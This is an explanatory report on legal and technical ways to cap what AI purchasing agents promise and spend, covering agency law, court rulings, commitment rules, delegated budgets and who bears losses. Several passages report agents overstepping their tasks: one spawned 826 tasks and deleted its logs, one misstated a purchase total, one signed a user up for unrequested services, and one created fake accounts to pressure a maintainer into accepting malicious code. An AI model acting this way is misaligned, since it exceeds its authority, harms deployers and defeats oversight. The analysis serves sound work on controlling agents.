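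## Can a custodian cap what an agent promises as well as what it pays?

Suppose the small firm's agent signs up for stock-control software at $900 a month, with a 12-month minimum and no early exit. The first payment is under the $5,000 cap, so the custodian releases it. But the agent has promised $10,800, and if the contract is binding, the firm will owe all of it whatever the custodian releases.

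To cap what an agent promises, a custodian has to affect whether the agent's contracts bind the firm. That depends on agency law and on how courts treat contracts made by software.

### When a promise binds the firm

If a human buyer made the same deal, they could bind the firm in two main ways under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American law. According to Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, the buyer has actual authority if they reasonably believe, from what the firm has told them, that the firm wants them to sign. They have apparent authority if the seller reasonably believes, because of something the firm said or did, that the buyer can bind the firm. A buyer who knows about the $5,000 cap has no actual authority to promise $10,800, but may well have apparent authority.

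DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a 1917 case about a secret limit of this kind. Thomas Edison's record company hired singers to perform live so that audiences could compare them with their recordings. The company allowed its hiring agent to promise payment only out of each recital's revenue. The agent promised fees without that condition, as was normal in the music business, and the singers didn't know about the restriction. The court held the company to the agent's promise.

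In a 2006 case, a man with an email address at a company called Recovery Express bought old railcars, and his cheque for $115,757 bounced. The court refused to make Recovery Express pay the seller, because an email address alone doesn't suggest that someone can buy railcars for a company. Otherwise, it reasoned, even a night watchman with a company email address could bind the firm.

The small firm is closer to Edison's position. It has put its agent in charge of purchasing, and a year of software is an ordinary purchase. A $400,000 order might make a seller wonder. But according to a 2011 American ruling cited in *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), sellers don't generally have to investigate an agent's limits unless something looks wrong. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that the law puts this risk on the firm because outsiders could not trust agents if the people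 behind them could keep the good deals and disown the bad ones.

An AI agent isn't an agent in this legal sense, because it isn't a person. DeMott writes that agency law treats a program as its user's instrument, like a typewriter or a fax machine. That is probably worse for the firm, because an instrument has no authority to exceed, and *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that people who want to escape a contract often argue that their agent exceeded its authority. In DeMott's view, the user bears the consequences of a program's malfunction even if nobody anticipated it. Some writers apply apparent authority to AI anyway. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* does so for a chatbot that issued an invalid discount code, focusing on what the business led customers to believe the chatbot could do.

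The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act also treats programs as tools. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 US states have adopted this model law. The legal presentation *Delegating to Machines* explains that under section 14, two programs can form a contract even if no human knew about it. The firm therefore can't escape the software contract just because the owner never saw it.

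But not every message from a program is a binding promise under section 14. If the firm has told the seller that its agent can only make proposals, a reasonable seller can't treat the agent's "yes" as final. This argument should work whether a court regards the AI as an agent or a tool, and it is the main legal basis a custodian would have for capping what the agent promises.

### What courts have held so far

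The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares. It replied that customers could apply for a reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused a refund. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

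The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that a customer reasonably relied on. It didn't decide that a chatbot's promises are binding, though people often cite the case for that. A custodian that signs contracts wouldn't have prevented the loss, because there was no contract for it to refuse. The case also suggests that small print is a poor way to announce a limit. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason for a customer to check one part of the website against another.

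*Quoine v. B2C2*, decided by the Singapore Court of Appeal in 2020, concerned contracts made by trading programs. A fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led the programs to trade at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2, which had profited from them, sued. A majority of the court held that the trades were binding contracts, formed when one program accepted the other's offer, even though no human knew that this would happen or on what terms.

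Quoine argued that the high price was a mistake B2C2 shouldn't be able to exploit. The court therefore asked what B2C2's programmer had known, from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. Quoine's argument would have been stronger if he had known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept the program's offer and had set out to take advantage. A seller that builds a program to trap confused AI agents might therefore lose its contracts. The stock-control seller probably wouldn't, because the agent made no mistake about the price or the length of the contract and only exceeded a limit that the seller didn't know about.

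The programs in *Quoine* always gave the same output for the same input. It will be harder to determine what a programmer had in mind with AI agents, because their output can vary. The court also observed that the traders had chosen "not to bargain for a right to review, confirm or invalidate" their programs' contracts. Any firm that deploys an agent could get such a right by requiring a custodian's signature, if it bargains for this before the agent starts dealing.

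Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* points out that Quoine and Air Canada both argued that the software was more than a tool, but for opposite reasons. Quoine wanted the program's knowledge to count as its user's, and Air Canada wanted to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer, but neither succeeded.

A Chinese ruling of January 2026 looks better for deployers. An AI app gave a user the wrong address for a university campus and promised to pay ¥100,000 if the address was wrong. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court held that this promise did not bind the app's provider. According to Sixth Tone, the court added that the developer had not authorised the system to express intent on its behalf. The small firm has given its agent that authority by having it place orders, so the firm shouldn't expect the same result.

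### New rules for contracts made by software

The UN's trade law commission adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which countries can enact. Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected (UNCITRAL, 2025). Other law decides the legal consequences of that attribution, but under this rule the firm couldn't claim that the software contract was the agent's and not its own.

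Article 8, which is optional, gives the firm a narrow exception. The seller can't rely on the deal if the firm could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that the firm didn't expect it. A seller who has never heard of the cap can usually rely on the deal. Even if the firm announced the cap, it might still lose, because a firm that hires a custodian in case its agent overspends can hardly argue that it could not reasonably have expected overspending.

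The firm would do better to use another part of article 7, which lets the parties agree on their own procedure for attribution. For example, the firm and a regular supplier could sign a framework contract under which an order counts as the firm's only if it carries the custodian's signature.

*ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers wording for such contracts. It is a working draft for the European Law Institute, which hasn't adopted it. Businesses could agree that a party isn't bound by its system's "unexpected outcomes", and could choose how to define them. One definition covers actions outside the limits written into the contract, and another covers actions outside the limits that the user set in its own system. A supplier should prefer the first, because it can read the limits in the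 contract.

Two terms in the draft could hurt a small firm. Some versions require the firm to give prompt notice if it rejects an order, and under one of them a firm that fails to do so remains bound. The custodian should send this notice, since the owner might not discover the order for weeks. Each party also warrants that its system's settings match the contract, so a firm that wrote a $5,000 limit into the contract but forgot to set it in its system would be in breach.

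### Three legal devices that reach promises

Framework contracts work only with sellers who sign them, but other legal devices limit promises even when the other party never agreed to a limit.

In a conservatorship, an American court puts someone in charge of the finances of an adult who can't manage them. In California, for example, a person whose estate has a conservator generally can't make contracts that bind the estate, although they can still buy necessities and may control an allowance. If Bill had such a conservator and signed the software contract, the seller probably couldn't collect from his estate.

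German law is less drastic. Under section 1825 of the Civil Code, a court can require a guardian's consent to some of an adult's contracts if this is necessary to avert a substantial danger to the adult or their property. The adult keeps the capacity to contract, but a contract that needs consent has no effect until the guardian approves it. If the seller asks the guardian for a decision and gets no answer within two weeks, the law treats the silence as a refusal. The adult can buy things outright with spending money from the guardian, but paying one instalment doesn't make the rest of a contract binding. A seller who didn't know about the court's order gets no special protection.

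The small firm would like a rule of this kind, because paying the first $900 would not commit it to the other $9,900. But only a court can impose either device, and both work by limiting a person's capacity to contract. The AI agent has no legal capacity to limit, and the firm can't have itself placed under guardianship on the ground that its purchasing software is unreliable.

The Roman peculium, by contrast, left a slave's promise valid but generally limited the master's liability to the value of the fund. This limit, which modern accounts tend to emphasise, had important exceptions. Digital Bytes cites the jurist Gaius, who explained that a master who appointed someone to run a business or a ship could be liable beyond the fund. An AI agent in charge of purchasing looks a lot like an appointed manager. According to Justinian's *Digest*, a collection of Roman legal writings, a shop owner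 could avoid liability for a manager's deals by posting a clear notice outside telling people not to deal with the manager. If rain or age made the notice unreadable, the owner was liable again. Heine and Quintavalla, in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, argue that Roman law used several remedies together to balance the interests of owners and outsiders. A modern version that copied only the limit would favour owners more than Roman law did.

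*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes a "digital peculium", similar to an escrow account, under which AI agents could be required to have registered capital or insurance to cover harm they cause. The fund would guarantee victims some money, but the small firm mainly wants to limit what it owes, and these aims conflict when a claim exceeds the fund. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns that the more independence people attribute to software, the more companies will try to limit their liability for it. A dishonest firm could give ten agents $500 each and let them all run up large debts. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* also warns that an agent under sanction could copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as some companies close to escape their debts and reopen under another name.

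Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation" that humans would own and AIs would run, and that would hold property and make contracts in its own name. A firm can get part of this effect now by setting up a subsidiary with $5,000 to do its purchasing, because the parent generally wouldn't owe the subsidiary's debts. But a careful seller would ask the parent for a guarantee, and courts sometimes hold a parent liable if it abuses the arrangement.

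| Device | Effect on the $10,800 contract | A seller who didn't know | Can the firm set it up alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatorship | It generally doesn't bind the estate | Usually can't collect from the estate | No, it takes a court |
| German consent rule | It has no effect until the guardian approves | Can't enforce it without approval | No, it takes a court |
| Peculium | It is valid, but the owner's liability stops at the fund | Collects up to the fund | No, it takes new law or the seller's agreement |
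| Custodian's signature | There is no contract until the custodian signs | Can probably enforce it | Yes, against sellers it has told |

### The commitment rule

The firm can borrow the timing of the German rule, so that the custodian decides before a promise takes effect and silence means no. The cap rule then needs to include promises:

spent + held + largest future obligation ≤ cap.

The largest future obligation is the most the firm could still have to pay under all of its agent's agreements, including the one it now wants to sign. Say the agent has spent $1,200 this month, another $300 is on hold, and it has no other agreements. The original software contract would bring the total to $12,300, so the custodian refuses to sign it. The agent can then ask the seller for different terms:

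| Offer | Largest obligation | Total against the cap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months at $900, no exit | $10,800 | $12,300 | Refuse |
| 12 months at $900, one month's notice and a $500 exit fee | $2,300 | $3,800 | Sign |
| Three months at $900, no renewal | $2,700 | $4,200 | Sign |
| $900 a month plus unlimited usage charges | No maximum | No maximum | Refuse |

The $2,300 consists of this month's $900, another $900 for the notice period and the $500 fee. It is the maximum only if someone cancels in time, so the custodian needs the power to cancel. The custodian has already counted next month's $900 when it falls due, but keeping the software for one more month creates a new $900 obligation, which uses part of the new month's cap. If the cap has no room for it, the custodian gives notice.

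This rule counts each dollar once, when the agent promises it, so the bank balance can still fall by more than $5,000 in a month. If the agent orders $5,000 of parts in March on 60 days' credit and buys $5,000 of boxes in May, the firm pays $10,000 in May. An owner who is short of cash needs a second limit, on the payments that fall due in any one month.

The rule is also strict about annual contracts, which are often cheaper. The owner could instead let the custodian count $900 against each of the next 12 monthly caps, leaving $4,100 a month for everything else. But without a further limit, the agent could promise the whole year's $60,000 on its first day. The firm could set a separate maximum for all outstanding promises, such as $12,000, to prevent this.

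The custodian also has to determine the most the firm could owe. A simple program can't do that from 30 pages of legal text, and an AI model might miss a renewal clause. A safer approach is to require a clause that limits everything the firm could owe, including fees and damages, to a stated sum. The firm can put this clause in a short standard form that takes priority over the seller's terms and that the program can match word for word. The program then only has to compare one number with the cap. The program's signature should cover the exact text, so that nobody can change 3 months to 36 afterwards.

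An escrow deposit can take the place of the signature. The custodian pays, say, $2,700 to a neutral third party, and the seller agrees to have no claim beyond that deposit. This is close to a peculium created by contract. Without the seller's agreement, the seller could take the $2,700 and sue for the rest.

### Telling the seller

A custodian's refusal to sign achieves little if the seller thinks the agent can bind the firm by itself. The firm could give sellers a notice such as "Our purchasing agent can negotiate but cannot accept. No agreement binds us without our custodian's signature or a deposit in escrow."

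The notice has to reach the seller before the deal, and the agent must not be able to leave it out. The owner can send it directly to regular suppliers, and the firm's email system can add it to every message from the agent. A website's checkout page has nowhere to put the notice, so the custodian should either place those orders itself, after applying the same rule, or block the agent from that site.

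The owner also has to follow the rule consistently. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Agentic AI Part II* suggests that a user's settings could show what an AI agent has actual authority to do, so a written cap is useful evidence. But it also suggests that a user who repeatedly lets an agent do a task without intervening may give it implied authority to continue. If the owner pays for three unsigned subscriptions without objecting, the fourth seller has a better argument that the signature was never necessary. An owner who wants to keep an unsigned deal should have the custodian sign it late.

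A public register could show every seller an agent's limit. Arbel and colleagues propose one in which an entry might show that an agent can commit its company to obligations of up to $10,000. The seller's software would check the entry in a fraction of a second, and a larger deal would fail, as a card payment does above the card's limit. Like a signed mandate, a fixed entry can't track how much the agent has already promised, so the register would also need a running total of promises, which Katz expected to be the hardest part of his scheme.

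Arbel and colleagues also doubt that sellers would check voluntarily. Checking costs money and could lose the seller a sale, and a seller who doesn't check can't be blamed for what it didn't know. They would therefore require businesses to verify an AI agent's credentials, and they suggest joint liability for businesses that don't.

### Objections to the rule

The rule caps what the agent can agree to pay, but the agent can also expose the firm to liabilities with no known maximum. Suppose the agent orders boxes with a design that turns out to belong to another company, and that company sues. The company never agreed to the clause limiting what the firm owes, so the clause doesn't bind it. The same is true of someone who relies on a false statement by the agent, as Moffatt relied on the chatbot. Courts also often refuse to enforce such a clause in cases of fraud, even against the seller,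 who agreed to it. The firm can buy insurance for some of these risks, and should have the custodian refuse any contract in which the firm promises to cover another party's losses without limit.

Another objection is that setting money aside is expensive. If the firm took the 12-month contract and put the remaining $9,900 in escrow, the deposit would shrink by $900 a month and average about $4,950 over the year. For a firm that borrows at 8%, that costs about $400, or just under 4% of the contract. This is tolerable for one contract but not for every order. A signature avoids most of the cost because the custodian records a hold against the cap without moving any cash. The firm can reserve escrow for sellers who don't trust it to pay.

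Sellers may also refuse. A large software company with standard terms is unlikely to rewrite them for a customer paying $900 a month. A local packaging supplier that already knows the owner has more reason to agree. Sellers who do agree may charge more, because a contract the custodian can cancel is worth less to them than a year's guaranteed income. If the software costs $1,050 a month without a commitment, the firm pays an extra $1,800 over a full year to limit what its agent commits to. The owner may decide this is too much and sign the annual contract personally.

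## What happens when the agent acts through third parties?

A custodian can check every payment from the small firm's account and sign every contract, and the firm can still get a bill that nobody there approved. The agent doesn't need to pay or sign if it can get someone else to do so at the firm's expense, or if it has money of its own. The custodian can see more of some routes than of others:

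| Route | What the custodian can see |
|---|---|
| Another agent does part of the task | Its payments, if they come from the capped account |
| A seller already has the firm's card, or bills later | The charge or the bill, after the purchase |
| The agent hires a person to buy or sign | The person's fee, but not what they buy or sign |
| The agent uses up computing time or other resources | An invoice weeks later, or nothing if the firm has paid in advance |
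| The agent earns money and keeps it elsewhere | Nothing |

An agent can take one of these routes without trying to escape its cap. In most of the known cases, it seems to have been trying to finish its task.

### The confused deputy

Most of these routes share a cause that programmers know from an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) recounts that customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging notes. The compiler also kept statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there, including the company's billing records. One customer named the billing file for the notes. The compiler had permission to write to that file, although the customer didn't, so it overwrote the records.

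Hardy calls the compiler a confused deputy because it "serves two masters". It got some of its authority from the customer and some from Tymshare, and had no way to keep the two apart.

A seller that has the firm's card on file is in much the same position. The agent can only ask for boxes, but the seller can charge the card, because the owner once gave it permission to do so for the owner's own orders. When the agent asks, the seller uses that wider permission, and nobody consults the custodian. Cloud platforms and hired buyers can fail in the same way, as can a second agent with a larger budget than the first. (Income is the exception, since the agent spends money it already controls.)

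The compiler's code was correct when Tymshare wrote it, and became wrong only when Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. Similarly, a saved card doesn't threaten the cap while only the owner uses the login. Once the owner shares that login with the agent, the agent can use the card to spend beyond the cap, even though the seller has changed nothing.

Tymshare first tried letting the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use for each file. Some programs soon needed more than two, and the rule for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy prefers that each request carry its own authority. The customer gives the compiler a "capability", which both identifies a file and permits writing to it. A customer who has no capability for the billing file can't direct the compiler to write to it. Hardy's company sold an operating system built this way, but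 his reasoning doesn't depend on the product.

A one-time card number is the equivalent for a purchase because it identifies the account and permits the charge. The custodian still has to keep track of the total.

### Agents that hire agents

Some models habitually delegate work. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 started helpers, known as sub-agents, in 89% of its runs, averaging 4.9 per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in roughly one run in eight. The paper attributes heavy delegation to the models' preferences rather than to better results. A firm that switches its agent to a new model could therefore go from hardly any helpers to about five per task without asking for them.

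An agent that delegates work to helpers can run up a large bill even if each helper spends a modest amount. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, reports that an OpenAI coding agent, running on a test version of GPT-5.5, started 826 child tasks from one prompt in July 2026. The agent was asked to check a user interface but expanded the job into work on servers, logins and a software release. The tasks used an estimated $78,000 of tokens, and the agent deleted most of the logs. The average was about $94 per task, so a limit of $100 on each would have allowed a total of up to $82,600.

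### Sellers that already have the card, or bill later

In *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), a Washington Post reporter asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. The reporter had logged Operator in to grocery services without thinking about the cards saved there. Operator bought a $13.19 carton on Instacart, and the tip and fees brought the total to $31.43. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask before any purchase, and said the agent had made a mistake.

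Operator also reported the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout page hid some of the fees. A custodian that relied on the agent's report would have missed more than a third of the cost. The reporter found out about the purchase from a credit card alert.

When a seller bills later, even the alert may come too late. In May 2026, an operator had an agent scan DN42, a hobbyist-run network. According to *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026), the agent rented five large servers from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. The bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours. AWS later reduced it to $1,894, but the operator still asked the community for donations.

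More companies may also become able to bill a firm without the owner's knowledge. Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for AWS services he had never requested, as Smith (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services*.

### A person who buys or signs

There is no known public case of an agent hiring someone to spend its owner's money to get around a limit. In the closest case, Operator paid a courier to deliver the eggs, but the courier did not commit the reporter to anything further.

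A buyer could commit the small firm to much more. Suppose the agent hires a local driver for $40 to collect $900 of parts, and the driver pays for them at the counter. The custodian approves the $40. The driver then asks for $940 and will probably get it, since people who reasonably spend their own money on someone else's instructions are generally entitled to reimbursement. To prevent this, the custodian should treat the job as a $940 commitment from the start, and refuse any job that covers expenses without a maximum.

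A person the agent hires to sign for the firm is harder to deal with. The firm's notice to sellers refers to its purchasing agent, so a seller who meets a human with the firm's paperwork may not think the notice applies. If the firm has let that person appear to speak for it, they may have apparent authority to bind it. The notice should therefore also mention people the agent hires.

### Computing time

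An agent can also run up costs without buying anything, through the paid calls it makes as it works. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from a Google Cloud and Mandiant report in which a financial company had an agent reconcile its ledger. The tool the agent used to handle a corrupted entry failed, and the agent kept trying to correct the problem. It made more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour, at a cost of about $50,000. Nobody had attacked it. At that rate, it would have used up the small firm's $5,000 in about six minutes.

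Larger companies can miss such costs for much longer. Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed project that used a Claude model to match authors with product listings, and didn't notice the overrun for five months, according to TechSpot's *Amazon spent $1.8 million on a failed AI project* (2026).

Sometimes there is no bill. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* that thieves stole an access key from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and used $600,000 worth of credits. METR wasn't paying for the tokens, so no money left its account, and nobody noticed for weeks. The thieves were people, but a custodian that watches only payments would also have missed an agent using the credits.

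Limiting the number of calls is a poor substitute for limiting their cost. In Khan's tests, some agents with a call limit spent more than ten times the intended budget. Holds are especially hard to set for reasoning models, because providers charge for a model's hidden reasoning as well as its answer. Khan recommends a limit on the provider's own servers where one is available, but a firm that uses two providers has to divide its computing budget between them.

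### Money the agent earns

The small firm's agent might sell surplus boxes for $600 through an online marketplace, leave the money in its marketplace balance and spend it on tape. The custodian would then see $5,000 of purchases when the agent had spent $5,600 of the firm's money. Store credit has the same effect. If a supplier gives the agent $400 of credit for returned parts, the custodian shouldn't also free $400 of the cap, because the agent could then spend the refund twice.

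In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) proposes that agents hold their own cryptocurrency wallets, sell services and use the proceeds to buy computing time and energy, so they can maintain themselves without a human handling the money. They could also borrow against their reputations, which would suffer if they didn't repay. If this worked as intended, the agent would keep running even if a custodian emptied its account. This is only a design, though, and there seems to be no documented case of an agent using its earnings to escape a cap.

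An agent in Xu's economy could borrow as Bill can. But the threat to its reputation might be a weak deterrent, because an agent can create a new identity at any time.

### Three helpers and a supplier on credit

Suppose the small firm's agent has three helpers buy packaging, parts and software. Each helper shops through a marketplace account with its own $5,000 monthly limit, which somebody copied from the agent's cap. The marketplaces charge a company card that the custodian doesn't watch. A separate parts supplier lets the firm owe up to $8,000 and gives it 30 days to pay.

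If the custodian sees only the main account, the most the firm can spend or owe in a month is

$5,000 + (3 × $5,000) + $8,000 = $28,000.

It could be worse if the firm pays the supplier early, since that makes room for another $8,000 of orders.

The firm can make two changes. It can remove the company card and carve the helpers' budgets out of the agent's $5,000, and it can have the supplier ask the custodian before shipping. Neither is enough without the other:

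| | Supplier ships without asking | Supplier must ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Limits copied to each helper | $28,000 | $20,000 |
| Budgets carved from the $5,000 | $13,000 | $5,000 |

With both changes, the agent could start a month by giving the packaging and parts helpers $1,500 each and the software helper $500, and keeping $1,500 for itself. The parts helper then orders $2,400 of parts on credit. The supplier asks the custodian, which refuses because the helper has only $1,500. The agent transfers $900 of its own budget to the helper, the custodian places a hold for $2,400, and the supplier ships. The other budgets now add up to $2,600, so the firm's total is still $5,000. When the bill arrives 30 days later, the custodian pays it without counting it against the new month's cap.

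The $5,000 covers only what the four agents buy. If the firm also pays for their computing time, it needs either a separate limit for that or a smaller cap on purchases.

### Budgets that only shrink

Custodians can extend this arrangement to helpers that have helpers of their own. If an agent spends c itself and gives its helpers budgets B₁, B₂ and so on, the rule is

c + B₁ + B₂ + … ≤ B,

where B is the agent's own budget. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that this is enough, starting from the bottom. A helper with no helpers spends only its own c, which is within its budget. If every helper's group stays within its budget, then the agent above them can't exceed B either, and the same step works at every level up to the top. Retries have to draw on the same money as the first attempt.

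The sum has to include the agent's own spending. An agent with a $2,000 budget that gives two helpers $1,000 each and then spends $300 itself has allowed $2,300 in spending. *Bounded Agents* (2026) states the rule that each ceiling on things like computing cost and the depth of delegation must be smaller than the one above it. That rule isn't enough to cap total spending, because three helpers with $1,900 each have smaller budgets than an agent with $2,000 but can together spend $5,700.

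Zhu and Wang point out that separate branches of delegation can meet again. For example, the packaging and parts helpers might each give $100 to a delivery helper for a shared van. If the van is cancelled, each should get $100 back. A custodian that kept no record of where the money came from might return the full $200 to each of them, creating an extra $200 of spending power.

Shrinking also works better for money than for permissions. $600 is clearly less than $2,000, but it isn't obvious whether "anything the workshop needs by Friday" is narrower than "packaging". *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a framework for delegating authority to agents, has no general way to rank such permissions and leaves the ranking to each field. The firm could avoid the problem by giving helpers lists of suppliers and products, but it would have to keep the lists up to date.

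These budgets mainly burden the deployer. In Wang's protocol, the owner must sign a certificate and policy for every new helper, and a parent agent can't approve its helper's requests. If the small firm's agent used 4.9 helpers for each of its 30 monthly orders, the owner would have to sign for 147 helpers a month and would probably soon stop reading the policies. A custodian could create helpers automatically and fund them from money the owner has already approved, which would be less strict but much more practical.

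No product has to support any of this. AP2, for instance, sets no rules for passing a budget from one agent to another. Even perfect shrinking budgets have no effect on a seller that never checks with the custodian.

### Which agents share a cap?

The custodian can combine the helpers' spending only if it knows that they work for the same firm. Arbel and colleagues explain that this could be difficult because agents can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish. In their opening example, a user agrees to let Claude improve a home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, which bring in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives to ask about access to a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that authorised the connection.

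If each of those eighteen Claudes had its own $5,000 cap, the user's total cap would be $90,000. Also, when a seller gives thirty days' credit, the helper that placed the order may be gone before the bill arrives.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which links an AI's actions to a human, from "thick" identification, which picks out each AI as a separate, lasting entity with its own goals. They think the law will need both. A cap needs only the thin kind, because the limit applies to the firm. The custodian doesn't have to decide whether eighteen copies are one agent or eighteen, as long as every request carries the firm's reference and counts towards the same total. Keeping a total for each model would be a mistake, since thousands of unrelated firms may use the same one.

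An agent that opens its own accounts can break the link between an account and a single agent. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (AISI (2026)) describes a cybersecurity test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code. It also reports that later agents in the same test found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Someone who counted spending by account could have mistaken several agents for one.

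A public register of agents and their limits could restore the link for honest agents. It should list the firm's cap once and attach every helper to it, because separate entries for each helper would repeat the mistake of the eighteen caps. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, discusses such registries and "Know Your Agent" checks, which are modelled on banks' checks on customers. A fake account wouldn't be in the register, so it would be caught only if the seller refused unregistered buyers.

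The algorithmic corporation that Arbel and colleagues propose goes further. An AI's act would legally count as the corporation's only with the corporation's digital certificate, so a helper without one couldn't commit the corporation to a purchase. But this would take new law, and someone would still have to keep the certificate away from agents that shouldn't have it.

Registration would cost a large company little but could be a nuisance for a firm with one agent and thirty orders a month. To keep the limit hidden from suppliers during negotiations, the register could show only whether a particular order is within it.

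### Income, saved cards and sellers' checks

The firm can have marketplaces pay everything the agent earns into the custodian's account, and ask suppliers to send refunds there instead of giving store credit, so that the cap applies to this money too. Income shouldn't raise the cap, or the agent could sell $1,500 worth of the firm's boxes for $600 and have $600 more to spend. This rule is a small burden except for a firm whose agent's main job is trading, which would need a higher cap or frequent approvals.

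Redirecting an agent's income to the custodian's account works only where somebody checks who owns an account. Gong notes that a software agent can't simply become a customer in conventional finance, because institutions check identity before they open an account. Cryptocurrency systems already let software control an address without identity checks, and a custodian can't redirect income from an address it doesn't know about.

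Removing saved cards is the easiest remedy and probably the one to start with. It would have stopped the egg purchase. The firm's staff may find it annoying to enter card details for every order, and subscriptions that depend on a saved card will lapse. Giving the agent its own logins, with no card attached, avoids most of these problems, but the agent could still order from suppliers that send invoices.

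Someone has to make those suppliers check with the custodian. A regular supplier may agree to do so before it ships, but the firm can't compel the rest, so Arbel and colleagues want the law to require sellers to check. A cloud platform could comply fairly easily because it already measures what each customer uses. A family business selling spare parts would have to install a system to check on a customer it has known for twenty years, and might prefer not to sell to agents at all.

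Exempting small orders would spare that business, but an agent could then avoid checks by splitting its purchases. If sellers had to check only orders above $500, it could spend $9,000 by placing thirty orders of $300 with different sellers. A duty to verify AI buyers also wouldn't apply when the agent sends the driver to the counter.

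## Who bears the loss when a cap fails?

Suppose a fault in the custodian's program lets the small firm's agent spend $7,000 in a month. The suppliers delivered what the agent ordered, so they keep their money, and somebody else has to bear the $2,000 above the cap. In a trust, the trustee would usually bear that loss.

### What a trustee has to pay back

If Bill's bank makes a payment the trust doesn't allow, the bank must cover the loss itself. Under West Virginia Legislature's *§44D-10-1002. Damages for breach of trust*, one state's version of the Uniform Trust Code rule, a trustee in breach must pay the greater of the amount needed to restore the trust and the trustee's profit from the breach. If the bank overpays a car dealer by $1,000 and secretly takes a $3,000 commission, it owes $3,000 rather than the $1,000 needed to restore the trust.

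Without this liability, the parent's limit would depend on the bank's goodwill. Even with it, the bank still profits from secret commissions if Bill discovers only some of them, and the trust document can excuse the bank from some of its liability. Under Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 1008. Exculpation of trustee*, such a clause can't cover bad faith or reckless indifference to the beneficiaries' interests, which leaves room to excuse ordinary carelessness.

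A company that holds the firm's money as a genuine trustee would have the same liability. Otherwise the firm must rely on its contract, and software contracts commonly limit the seller's liability to a year's fees. If the custodian charges $50 a month, that limit is $600, so the firm would bear $1,400 of the $2,000. The contract should instead require the custodian to repay everything above the cap.

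The firm has even less protection if its "custodian" is a credit card with a low limit. The limit protects the bank from lending too much, and if the bank lets a charge exceed it, the firm still owes the money. The agent's provider is unlikely to cover the loss either. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users of its agents are responsible for the transactions the agents make, and must monitor their accounts and raise any errors with the bank or payment company.

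### When the customer gave the agent the card

US law protects cardholders well against thieves but poorly against people they trusted with the card. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, part of Regulation Z, limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, including on business cards. If a thief uses only a firm's card number to order $9,000 of laptops online, the firm owes nothing, because nobody presented the card itself.

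A charge is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. The commentary makes cardholders liable when they give a card to someone, such as a relative or co-worker, who then exceeds the authority given. If courts treat an AI agent the same way, a firm that gives its agent a card and a $5,000 limit owes the full $9,000 if the agent spends that much.

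The firm can avoid liability for later charges by telling the bank that the agent may no longer use the card. A custodian should be able to send that notice itself, since the owner may be asleep. Telling the bank about the $5,000 cap probably isn't enough, because the commentary refers to notice that the person's use is "no longer authorized", not to a partial limit.

Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. Under CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives someone access is "fully liable" if that person exceeds their authority, until the consumer notifies the bank. Regulation E doesn't protect the small firm, because it covers only natural persons with household accounts. It also excludes accounts that a bank holds under a genuine trust agreement. A consumer who set up a trust to control an agent could therefore hold the trustee liable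 but would lose the federal protection.

Both commentaries use human examples, and Regulation E defines a "person" as a human or an organisation. That wording probably doesn't help the customer. If the agent is only a tool, the customer made the transfer, and if the agent's provider made the transfer, the customer gave the provider access.

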